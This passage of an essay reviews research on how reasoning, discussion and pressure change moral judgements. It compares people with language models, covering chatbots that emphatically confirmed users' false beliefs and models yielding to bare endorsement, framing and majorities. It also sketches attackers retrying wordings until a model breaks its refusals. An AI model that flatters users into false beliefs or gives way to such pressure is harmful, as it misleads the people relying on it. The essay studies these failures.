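In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users apparently penalize harm only once they have noticed it, so developers who train chatbots to earn good ratings can't rely on users to penalize harm they miss. Risky conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too.

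The low rates in the logs are compatible with the large effects in persuasion experiments. The logs record how often worrying conversations arise when people choose the subject themselves, while the experiments measure how far a chatbot can move someone when it argues for a position.

The logs also contain a form of deference to authority that Milgram didn't study. In rare cases, users gave Claude authority over them unprompted, calling it "Master" or asking its permission for everyday decisions. Among the risky conversations, those in which users deferred most were the most likely to show signs of actual harm, though people in a crisis may be both more deferential and more easily harmed.

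False beliefs, however, came mostly from Claude agreeing with users. Most often, a user suggested something, such as that they were the target of a conspiracy, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user then built on the confirmation. Most persuasion experiments instead have chatbots argue for a position that the researchers chose. Mercier's case for human wariness relies heavily on people comparing new messages with what they already believe, which offers no protection against a chatbot that agrees with them.

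## Studies in which reasoning corrects moral judgement

A chatbot that agrees with its user removes the disagreement that might have made the user reconsider. Many of the experiments so far varied only irrelevant influences. In others, researchers gave people relevant reasons, or had them argue with someone who disagreed, and recorded whether they changed their minds or conduct.

### Strong and weak arguments about Julie and Mark

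In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene ran an experiment close to the one that the dumbfounding studies lacked. They gave 142 people the story of Julie and Mark with either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, so disgust is a poor guide when contraception rules children out. The weak one was that more lovemaking means more love in the world. Some people answered immediately and others had two minutes to think. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people who had the two minutes.

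People who merely give in to arguments, or who ignore them, would not show this pattern. But the result did not replicate when Herec and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment twice with Czech students. In the first sample of 347, neither the quality of the argument nor the time to think made a difference. In the second, of 717, the strong argument worked very slightly better than the weak one, whether or not students had two minutes to think.

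Paxton and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to the greater good when judging moral dilemmas if they had first solved puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* lists two attempts to repeat this result, and both failed.

The Czech results suggest that a short pause does not protect people from bad arguments. They are weaker evidence that people can't tell good arguments from bad, because the strong argument has an obvious gap. It explains away disgust, but many people condemn Julie and Mark because of the risk to their family, which the argument does not address.

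### What a pause for thought does

Greene proposed that slow reflection favours the greater good and fast intuition favours rights and duties. If so, making people hurry should change their verdicts. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies, with 14,003 participants in total, that tested this prediction on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. In some studies, researchers told people to think carefully or made them wait. In others, they rushed people, tired them out, or had them memorize patterns while they judged. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant.

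*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports one of the larger experiments, with 1,102 participants. Those under time pressure chose the greater good in 48.6% of dilemmas, and those who had to wait did so in 45.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer each moral dilemma twice. People gave the first answer within seconds while holding a complicated pattern of dots in memory, which left them little capacity to reflect. They could take as long as they liked over the second. Most people who favoured the greater good in their second answer had already favoured it in their first. A wish to look consistent does not seem to explain this, because in a separate test where people answered only once, without hurry, 85.4% favoured the greater good, compared with 84.5% in the main study's final answers.

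If so, reflection often confirms a verdict rather than correcting it. But a first answer that already takes account of how many people will die is based on a relevant reason. Persuaders who rush people into answering without reflection would then gain less than dual-process theory suggests, at least on simple dilemmas. Reflection would also be weak evidence that a person's judgement has improved.

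In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) warns against assuming that the deliberate answer is correct. The dilemmas in these studies have no agreed answers, so none of the studies could have shown that reflection improved verdicts. What people reflect on may matter more than how long they take. In the experiments in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about reasons for their choices gave more weight to moral rules, the opposite of what Greene's theory would suggest. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, differences in time spent didn't consistently explain the effect.

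### One counterexample to a principle

Philosophers often test a principle by looking for a case where it gives the wrong answer. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tried this with people recruited online. They chose a principle most people strongly endorse, that in life-or-death situations one should always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives. In their counterexample, a surgeon could save five people by killing one patient and using the organs, and hardly anyone accepts killing the patient.

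Participants judged a series of stories, some about morality and some not. The last story was the transplant case for half the participants. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on an unmarked slider, among several unrelated statements, and rated it again about six hours later. Those who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less, both immediately (d = 0.79) and after the delay (d = 0.59).

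A second experiment replicated this and added a group who first rated the principle six hours later. A randomly chosen person from the control group still had a 67% chance of agreeing with it more than someone who had read the transplant case, where 50% would mean no effect. People had apparently revised their view of the principle before anyone asked them about it. However, only about a third of the original participants in each experiment came back for the later session. Their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who dropped out, which makes biased dropout less of a concern, but the later comparison in the second experiment includes only 53 people.

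This looks like reasoning, because people cannot consistently hold that a principle always applies while rejecting what it requires in one case. But some participants' moral views may have changed less than their ratings did. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that people may at first have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing an innocent person. If so, they would have learned from the transplant case what the sentence meant, without changing their moral views.

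People could have kept the principle and approved of the surgeon, as a committed utilitarian would say they should have. They may have given up the principle because they were surer of their verdict on the surgeon. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, with only the names changed. The transplant verdict was the steadiest, with 8% of people moving to the other side of the scale, compared with 20% for the least steady dilemma. Across all six, 49% of ratings changed and 14% moved to the other side of the scale, and few of the changes seemed to come from people thinking of a reason.

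As with the order effects among philosophers, a persuader could exploit this by choosing which cases people see. Someone who saw only cases that count against one theory would gradually move towards its rival, even though each step would be reasonable.

### Reasons that leave most people where they were

When someone else supplies the reasons, most people keep their original decision. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both, and choose again. Reading only opposing reasons changed slightly more decisions than reading only supporting ones. Whichever reasons they read, people were more likely to keep their choice than change it, and they rated the reasons on their own side as better.

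In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (2019), Stanley, Henne and colleagues repeated the procedure with 3,001 Americans and five political questions on which many people have no settled view, such as fracking and standardized tests. Of the 1,000 people who read eight reasons for each side, 85 changed their position. Another 2,001 read reasons for one side only, and 208 of them changed their position. Even if all 208 had read only opposing reasons, about four in five of the people given only opposing reasons would have kept their position.

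On average, people who read both sides and did not switch rated their own side's reasons about 1.8 points higher than the other side's on a nine-point scale. This gap isn't necessarily bias, because someone who holds a view for good reasons should rate those reasons highly. But it remained after the researchers controlled for how much people knew beforehand, how many of the reasons were new to them, and whether they said they had based their decision on reasons.

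Both papers interpret low rates of change as resistance. That interpretation is too strong for people who read both sides, because eight reasons for a position and eight against it should leave most people roughly where they started. The researchers also took the reasons from interest groups and popular websites, and didn't vary how good the reasons were.

The exception was the gold standard, the policy of tying a currency to gold. Support fell from 51.5% to 44.6% among people who read both sides, moving towards the view of nearly all economists. Participants probably also had fewer fixed opinions on this question than on the others. People update readily in other settings where they have little personal stake. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* reports that people revised their judgements of how fairly someone had acted when they later learned relevant context.

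### Classes that changed what students bought

Reading a list of reasons for a few minutes may not be enough to change a considered view. The strongest evidence that moral argument changes conduct comes from university classes, partly because the researchers did not have to rely on students' self-reports.

For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to one of two topics. Some read a philosopher's argument against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. The university's restaurants then supplied 13,642 receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 included meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% among students who had discussed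 eating meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

The students who had studied meat were also more likely to agree that eating meat from factory farms is unethical (43%, compared with 29% of the others). Most of the students who agreed presumably still ate some meat, but judgement and conduct at least changed in the same direction, which did not happen in Milgram's experiments.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the three researchers repeated the study with 730 students. Agreement rose from 37% to 54%, and the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 51% to 42%. That share stayed constant among students who hadn't taken the class, though this time the comparison group was not random. Half the students in the class also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The film made no detectable difference to their opinions, although it may have reduced their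 meat purchases a little further. This suggests that the change in opinion came mostly from the argument and discussion.

In a similar study at another American college, Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante randomly assigned students to hear a talk on meat's effects on the climate and health. Students who heard it bought less meat, and were still buying less three years later.

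The students may have changed because they accepted the argument, or because they picked up from a teaching assistant and classmates that eating meat was becoming embarrassing. The reading also argued for only one side. Assigning a clever defence of factory farming might have led students to buy more meat, but nobody has tested this.

A semester-long course on many topics avoids some of that one-sidedness. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 Princeton students through an introductory course that presented arguments for and against issues such as abortion, euthanasia and reparations for slavery. The students' views on 12 controversies moved about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale than those of 62 students who did not take the course, and they reversed a view more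 often.

The students who said they now relied less on intuition changed their views more. Those who said they relied more on deliberation were more confident, but did not change their views more. Oktar and colleagues conclude that argument works mainly by making people doubt their gut reactions. However, students chose to take the course, and the study counted changes of view in any direction, so it shows that teaching made students' opinions change but doesn't show that the opinions improved.

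### Arguments for giving money away

Arguments can also get people to give money. In *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior* (2020), Matthew Lindauer and colleagues tested Singer's argument that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child from drowning in a pond, you should make a similar sacrifice for a distant child. The argument raised donations about as much as a photograph and story of one child in need did. Combining the two didn't raise donations more than either alone.

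Earlier studies had failed to find that philosophical arguments increased charitable giving, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman held a public contest for one that would. They tested the entries on people who could donate part of a possible $10 bonus. The winning argument, by Lindauer and Singer, raised the average donation from about $2.60 to about $4. Lindauer and Singer described how cheaply a charity can prevent blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, and asked readers what they would pay if their own child had it. Their argument combines a relevant reason with a vivid appeal to feeling, so it is a poor test of whether reasons work without feeling.

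### Reasoning as a way of arguing

Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved for exchanging reasons with others. According to their argumentative theory, people use it to justify themselves, to persuade, and to judge other people's justifications and arguments. They therefore think psychologists should study reasoning in discussion rather than in people thinking alone. They expect people to be biased and lazy when producing reasons, because it takes little effort to offer the first argument that comes to mind and wait for objections. They expect people to be more demanding when judging someone else's reasons, which fits Mercier's argument that humans are wary.

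The choice blindness researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall helped Emmanuel Trouche and Mercier test this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved logical problems and explained their answers. They then evaluated what seemed to be another person's answer and explanation for each problem, but one of these was secretly their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had written minutes before, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid. Together with the park study, in which volunteers defended answers they had never given, this suggests that people examine a position much less carefully when they think it's theirs.

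People make use of this asymmetry when they discuss a problem. David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle in which they had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of small groups. A group needs just one member with the right answer, provided that person can explain it and the others recognize a good explanation.

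Moral questions rarely have an answer that a member of the group can demonstrate. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, Mercier and Sperber consider whether solitary reasoning might work better on moral questions than on others, or whether even sound arguments might fail on them. The card puzzle can't answer either question, but it does show that people can reason poorly alone and still reason well in groups. Experiments on people alone, such as Stanley's, may therefore underestimate how well moral argument works. Megan Phelps-Roper, for instance, saw her church's double standard when an opponent pointed it out.

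### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to create the best conditions for group reasoning. Organizers first survey a random sample of the public. Participants then receive briefing materials that advisers from opposing sides have checked, discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterward, they answer the same survey in private. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus, which removes one reason to give in to a majority.

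America in One Room brought together 523 registered voters near Dallas for a long weekend in 2019, while a control group of 844 answered the same surveys without attending. Fishkin and colleagues reported that the two parties moved closer together on most of the questions where they had been furthest apart. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell by about half. Democratic support fell for some expensive proposals, including a government savings bond for every newborn. Attendees still differed from the control group in their voting a year later.

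These are large changes on questions where campaign advertising has almost no effect. The control group rules out the news as an explanation, but participants may still have wanted to please the hosts. The design also can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the briefing, the experts, or four days with pleasant people from the other party. Convergence doesn't show that the new views are correct, because one party may have been right before the two moved toward each other.

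### An AI system that drafts common ground

In-person deliberation requires moderators and hotels, which are expensive, so Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to do some of a moderator's work. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), small groups of people in the United Kingdom privately wrote their opinions on a question. The system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one that won a simulated vote. Members criticized the statement, and the system revised it.

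The research involved 5,734 people in all. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together afterwards. The successful statements gave some space to critics' objections instead of only restating the majority's opinion. The results held in a virtual assembly that the researchers recruited to represent the British population. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, some of the researchers argue that such systems could let far more people take part without giving up equality or depth.

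Participants read a statement and replied to it instead of arguing with one another directly, so the experiment tests whether people can agree on a text more than whether they respond to each other's reasons. The system also did not check facts, so a group that began with a shared mistake could have agreed on a well-written statement of it. Because the system influences the outcome through its drafts, a mediator that slightly favoured one side in every draft might shift a group without making an argument that anyone could object to, much as the chatbots in Lyu's experiment taught a moral theory through twenty reasonable conversations.

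### Groups that become more extreme

Discussion can also strengthen a group's original leaning. Psychologists call this group polarization and have found it since the 1960s, when Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students who already liked de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him as a group.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie studied how group discussion changes people's political and moral opinions. They recruited 63 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and had them discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal, and the Colorado Springs groups mostly became more conservative. Group members also agreed with each other more after the discussion, even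 when they gave their opinions anonymously, so they were not just conforming in public.

The same happens with punishment. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied about 500 mock juries deciding how much a company should pay for its wrongdoing. In 27% of them, the award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had favoured before discussion.

Members of a like-minded group move further toward the side they already favour partly because they mostly know arguments for that side. Each member hears some new ones and shifts in response. Responding to each argument singly is reasonable, but members err when they treat the arguments they have heard as a fair sample of those that exist. People also shift to keep up with the group, regardless of the arguments.

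In an experiment by Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Linda Skitka, described in The Jury Expert, people who saw their opinion of torture as a moral matter were less likely to change it under group pressure.

Fishkin's groups and the Colorado groups all discussed contested politics face to face, but their opinions changed in different ways. The most obvious difference is that Fishkin's random sample of the country included people who disagreed, while the Boulder participants broadly agreed on the issues. Fishkin's participants also had balanced briefings, moderators and far more time, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from disagreement alone.

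### When discussion helps

Real disagreement is the best-supported of the conditions under which deliberation seems to help. The results from the card puzzle, the mock juries and the Colorado groups all fit the idea that people find faults in other people's arguments but seldom in their own, so that when everyone already agrees, nobody looks for faults in the arguments they share.

The evidence on time is weaker. Two minutes of thinking had no effect on the Czech students, nor did 15 seconds on the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, while a 50-minute class and a four-day event changed opinions. But participants in the longer studies also had readings, opponents and teachers. Time may matter mainly because people need it to hear objections and find out whether they can answer them.

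Accurate information matters because people can reason well from false premises to a bad conclusion. In deliberative polls, both sides checked the briefing materials, which no participant could have done alone. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, chatbots' false claims persuaded people about as well as their true ones.

Researchers have examined control of the agenda less than the other conditions, because they set the agenda themselves in nearly all these studies. Teachers assigned the reading on meat, Horne and colleagues selected the transplant case, and Fishkin's organizers picked the issues and the experts. They all seem to have meant well, and Fishkin's team worked hard to be fair. But a dishonest organizer could keep the moderators, the small groups and the private survey, and slant only the briefing.

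None of these studies exposed deliberating participants to a hostile persuader. Paxton's study used a weak argument, but no one was trying to make it persuasive. America in One Room had no planted participants following a script, and Tessler's groups had no members trying to steer the final statement. The results therefore concern average-case robustness under favourable conditions. They show that reasons can change moral judgement and conduct, sometimes for years, but not how much of this change survives when someone is trying to undermine it.

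The charity contest came closest to a search for the most effective attempt at persuasion. Many writers competed, and the winner was the text that raised the most money in an experiment. The organizers wanted to know whether any argument could work, and the cause was good. But the procedure selects for whatever makes people give, whether or not the reasoning is sound, and it would work equally well for a fraudulent charity.

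## Whether people are harder to manipulate than language models

Attackers search for effective texts against language models too, trying one wording after another until a model does something its developers trained it to refuse. Raphaël Millière thinks people hold out far better against this kind of trick, and that deliberation is the reason. His argument in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* has four steps:

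1. Someone can mislead a language model by setting one of its norms against another, such as being helpful against avoiding harm.
2. People face similar tricks and resist them far better.
3. They resist better because they can deliberate about which norm matters more in the situation.
4. Language models therefore need the same capacity.

Millière uses "deliberation" to mean weighing conflicting norms against each other. He follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that a duty can be a reason to act without settling what to do. Someone who has made a promise has a duty to keep it, but if they can prevent a serious accident only by breaking it, the duty to prevent harm is stronger. Millière applies this to an employee who receives an urgent request for access to locked files from someone claiming to be a colleague with a deadline. The employee ought to help colleagues but also to protect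 the files. A careful employee considers what would happen if they refused and whether there is a safe way to help. Millière thinks the usual training of chatbots gives them only dispositions to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, not the ability to weigh one norm against another.

Millière accepts the obvious objection that people fall for these tricks too, but replies that they mostly do so when they don't deliberate properly, because they are hurried or overloaded, miss the conflict, or go with their first response. He adds that training helps, and that officials who handle national security secrets are remarkably resistant. He also thinks AI developers should aim to make their models more resistant than people, just as we would want self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers.

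The first part of this reply risks making his third premise impossible to refute, because if every failure shows that someone didn't deliberate properly, no failure can count against deliberation. The premise can be tested only if there is some sign of deliberation other than success. The most obvious sign is time and effort, and by that standard some people deliberated and still failed. The philosophers who took twice as long over the boxcar cases were just as affected by the order of the cases.

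### The same questions for people and models

The best evidence for the second premise would come from trying the same trick on people and models. Millière says people are "far more resilient" but cites no study that makes this comparison. His sources on people describe how they are deceived, and in the office key experiment, more than half of the unwarned employees gave their keys to a stranger. There is no equivalent figure for chatbots because they can't be given the same test.

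The most direct comparison between people and models concerns the wording of questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. In an example from the technology news site 404 Media, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Answering "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" means staying, but "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" means leaving. People didn't show this bias, and a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, gave the same result.

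This is a clear mistake, and anyone who knows about it can get either recommendation by choosing how to ask. People avoid it, which supports the second premise. But their advantage may not extend to other kinds of rewording, such as the switch from lives saved to deaths that changed so many philosophers' judgments.

The result gives less support to the third premise. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found the bias in the version trained as a chatbot, but not in the raw model that had only learned to predict text. Chatbot training seems to have added the bias, which fits Millière's complaint about that training. But the raw model presumably deliberates no better than the chatbot, so the result doesn't show that deliberation keeps people free of the bias. The other models in the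 comparison were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, all now old.

A second comparison varied features that might be morally relevant. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) asked 22 models and 132 people whether to break a moral rule, for instance by killing a gang leader to save hostages. Some versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and some replaced strangers with family. Putting family at risk made people 12.2 percentage points more willing to break the rule, vivid suffering 10.5 points, and explicit benefits 8.3 points. Most of the models' shifts were between 5 and 15 points, but most models responded more to explicit benefits than to the other two changes.

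People and models therefore moved by similar amounts for different reasons. This doesn't show which group is more robust, because benefits matter in many moral theories and family matters in some. But it suggests that a manipulator would need different stories for each group. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to whether the same changes would move it. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3. Sauter and Schirmer switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, though switching it back on made little difference.

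The shifts also measure different things. Sauter and Schirmer pooled the 132 people into one imaginary respondent, and each person saw only one version of a dilemma. A 12-point shift could mean that about one person in eight would have given a different verdict and the rest would have given the same one. In a model, it means the same system became 12 points more likely to choose a given answer.

Small changes in format can make such comparisons unreliable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people are unreliable. People and models can also be treated differently when they are given the same questions. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*,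 researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact questions that people had answered in earlier studies, but when a model declined to answer, they told it to choose one of the options.

### Rewording a quarrel

Other recent tests have no human participants but show more about what changes a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a separate model rewrite the posts without changing the underlying conflict, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault.

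| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (at least one disagreement in three identical runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The whole story, retold in neutral first or third person | 24.3% |
| The instructions, which now asked for an explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions, which the researchers left out | 55.0% |

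Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than asking again did (first row), so they may have had no effect. The retellings clearly had one. Most of it seems to come from removing the forum's style and its usual closing question, rather than from the change in point of view, which is Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's explanation. The original posts were already in the first person, and retelling them in a neutral first person still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third person.

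Trying to sway a verdict could backfire. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault when he ended by asking whether he had done anything wrong, but three blamed him when he ended by saying he didn't think he had. A human reader might also find him less sympathetic, but his confidence afterwards has little bearing on whether he should have said anything about the tea.

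*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and came closer to measuring both a slip rate and an uptake rate. It simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Pro for advice on one of 200 dilemmas. Another model scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

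The models' advice changed in response to relevant new facts but not to remarks about the weather, as a robust judge's would. For example, if a model advised a user to expose wrongdoing at the resort where they were staying, the user might add that they had no internet connection and were leaving in two hours. In the everyday dilemmas, such facts moved the advice by up to 0.66 points in the appropriate direction.

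The models did worse when the user stated an opinion at the start. GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models moved towards it by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, and they were more likely to offer reasons tailored to the user's view. Claude didn't move significantly, but it also responded least to relevant facts. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, new reasons in favour of acting moved it by only 0.15 points on average. Some of its resistance to users' opinions may therefore be like the stubborn judge's, though it could also reflect sensible caution about letting AI systems take risks.

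Switching the order of the reasons for and against also reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. When the two reasons came in separate messages, the later one had more influence on the advice. Some of these reversals may be noise, since Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, but noise wouldn't consistently favour the later reason. People's verdicts also depend on order, but Tennant and colleagues didn't test human advisers on these conversations.

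### Bare endorsement

While users in Tennant's study gave reasons or opinions, Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told models that experts or a majority favoured an answer, without saying why. They tested nine older models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on factual and moral questions with two possible answers. The favoured answer was sometimes the one the test counted as correct and sometimes the other one.

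| | Corrected a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, average of nine models | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral questions, average of nine models | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Factual questions, GPT-4o | 20.9% | 6.4% |
| Moral questions, GPT-4o | 15.3% | 13.1% |

On moral questions, the models yielded about equally often to pressure towards the official answer and pressure away from it. Kim and Flanigan call this directional blindness, and it looks like the gullible judge's behaviour. But before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the official ones only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, we would expect it to yield equally often in both directions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models can't tell good moral advice from bad, although it does show that bare endorsement often changed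 their moral answers.

The most recent models also yield to majorities, at least on low-stakes questions. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They asked each model a hundred times to fill a gap in a sentence, then showed it the answers of invented participants and had it choose from two plausible words and two fillers.

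When ten participants agreed on a word that a model already sometimes used, the model chose it 49 percentage points more often, with increases ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For words the model had never used, the increase was 30 points if the word meant nearly the same as the model's usual choice and zero if the meaning was very different.

Choosing another good word because others prefer it is harmless, so this isn't a moral failure. But the pattern is similar to one suggested for people, in which framing brings out views they already partly hold. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou propose that someone could lead a model a long way through small, plausible steps. They didn't test this, and the mixed record of the foot-in-the-door technique is a reason for caution.

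Equal rates of conformity in people and language models could have quite different causes. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses the rate of about 32% from Solomon Asch's experiments on people as a reference point for models that see seven other participants give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Asch's participants could see the right answer for themselves, and many presumably conformed to avoid looking odd in front of a room of people. No one has established that a model reading a list of answers has such a motive.

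### What deliberation adds

If deliberation protects people from manipulation, more reasoning should make models harder to sway. Researchers can test this prediction more easily in models than in people, because developers now train models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Results so far don't support a general rule.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) adapted an online shopping experiment designed for people. They had 3,600 AI agents buy groceries with or without extended reasoning. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some shops steered the agents with a default option and others with social influence. Reasoning weakened the effect of the default, mainly in the larger models, but strengthened the effect of social influence, mainly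 in the smaller ones.

A default is little evidence of a product's quality, whereas other shoppers' preferences are at least weak evidence of it. Agents that reasoned more may have given more weight to something that looked like a reason. If so, deliberation would protect against influences that offer no reasons but not against those that offer poor ones. Chatbots persuade people in much the same way when they make confident but false claims. However, the agents were choosing groceries rather than making moral decisions.

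The results of the moral tests are no more encouraging. In Kim and Flanigan's tests, asking models to reason first increased both good and bad compliance, while telling them to judge independently reduced both. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only how they asked for a verdict, four models trained to reason at length changed 19.4% of their verdicts, compared with 22% to 28% for the ordinary models. The reasoning models were least consistent on the posts where they most often rechecked their conclusions, but hard cases probably cause both, so this doesn't show that rechecking makes verdicts less consistent.

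Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about moral questions in four steps. The models switched ethical theories between consecutive steps more than half the time, for example from duties to consequences. Answers with unstable reasoning were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion. But in a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, forcing a model to stick to one theory cut its accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. Considering several theories seems useful, so consistency alone isn't a good measure of moral reasoning.

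Millière could reply that none of this is genuine deliberation. He argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that models trained to reason still lack a robust ability to resolve conflicts between norms. He may be right, but then the tests don't show whether genuine deliberation would protect a model, and the case for step four depends on the evidence about people.

That evidence doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation either. Suspicion could explain why warnings helped in the office key experiment, since an employee who has just heard about a trick can recognize it without weighing any duties. Habit would also protect people, since someone who never gives keys to strangers will refuse every impostor. Millière says that security training shapes people's intuitive responses as well as their reflective ones. But a trained habit is a disposition to respond to certain inputs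 in certain ways, and he considers such dispositions too shallow in models. The officials he cites as resistant to manipulation may succeed mostly because they follow strict rules about what they can discuss.

A third possibility is that people are harder to manipulate because they can take longer to respond. Two minutes of thinking didn't reliably help people reject a weak argument, but a person who waits until the next day to answer may mention the request to a colleague who knows it is a fraud. The delay would then help even if the person gave the request no further thought.

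Researchers could separate these explanations by sending employees a mixture of fraudulent and genuine requests. One group would write down the reasons for and against complying before answering, a second would receive a warning, a third would follow a fixed rule, and a fourth would have to wait an hour. A rule of refusing every request would stop the frauds but also turn away colleagues with a good reason to ask. If Millière is right, the group that weighed the reasons should refuse the frauds while still helping the colleagues. The same test would work on AI agents, with adapted instructions.

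### Fresh attempts and identical copies

Even a perfectly matched test would leave out a large difference between people and models. A model can start each conversation with no memory of the last, so an attacker can keep trying until something works, whereas a person would remember the first few attempts and stop answering.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou can ask a model the same question a hundred times because it doesn't remember its earlier answers. People do remember, and may repeat themselves to look consistent, as the liberals judging Chip and Tyrone apparently did. Repeated tests can make people look steadier than they are. Researchers can also try far more manipulative tactics on a model than an ethics committee would let them try on a person, so the worst human failures are more likely to appear in court records than in experiments.

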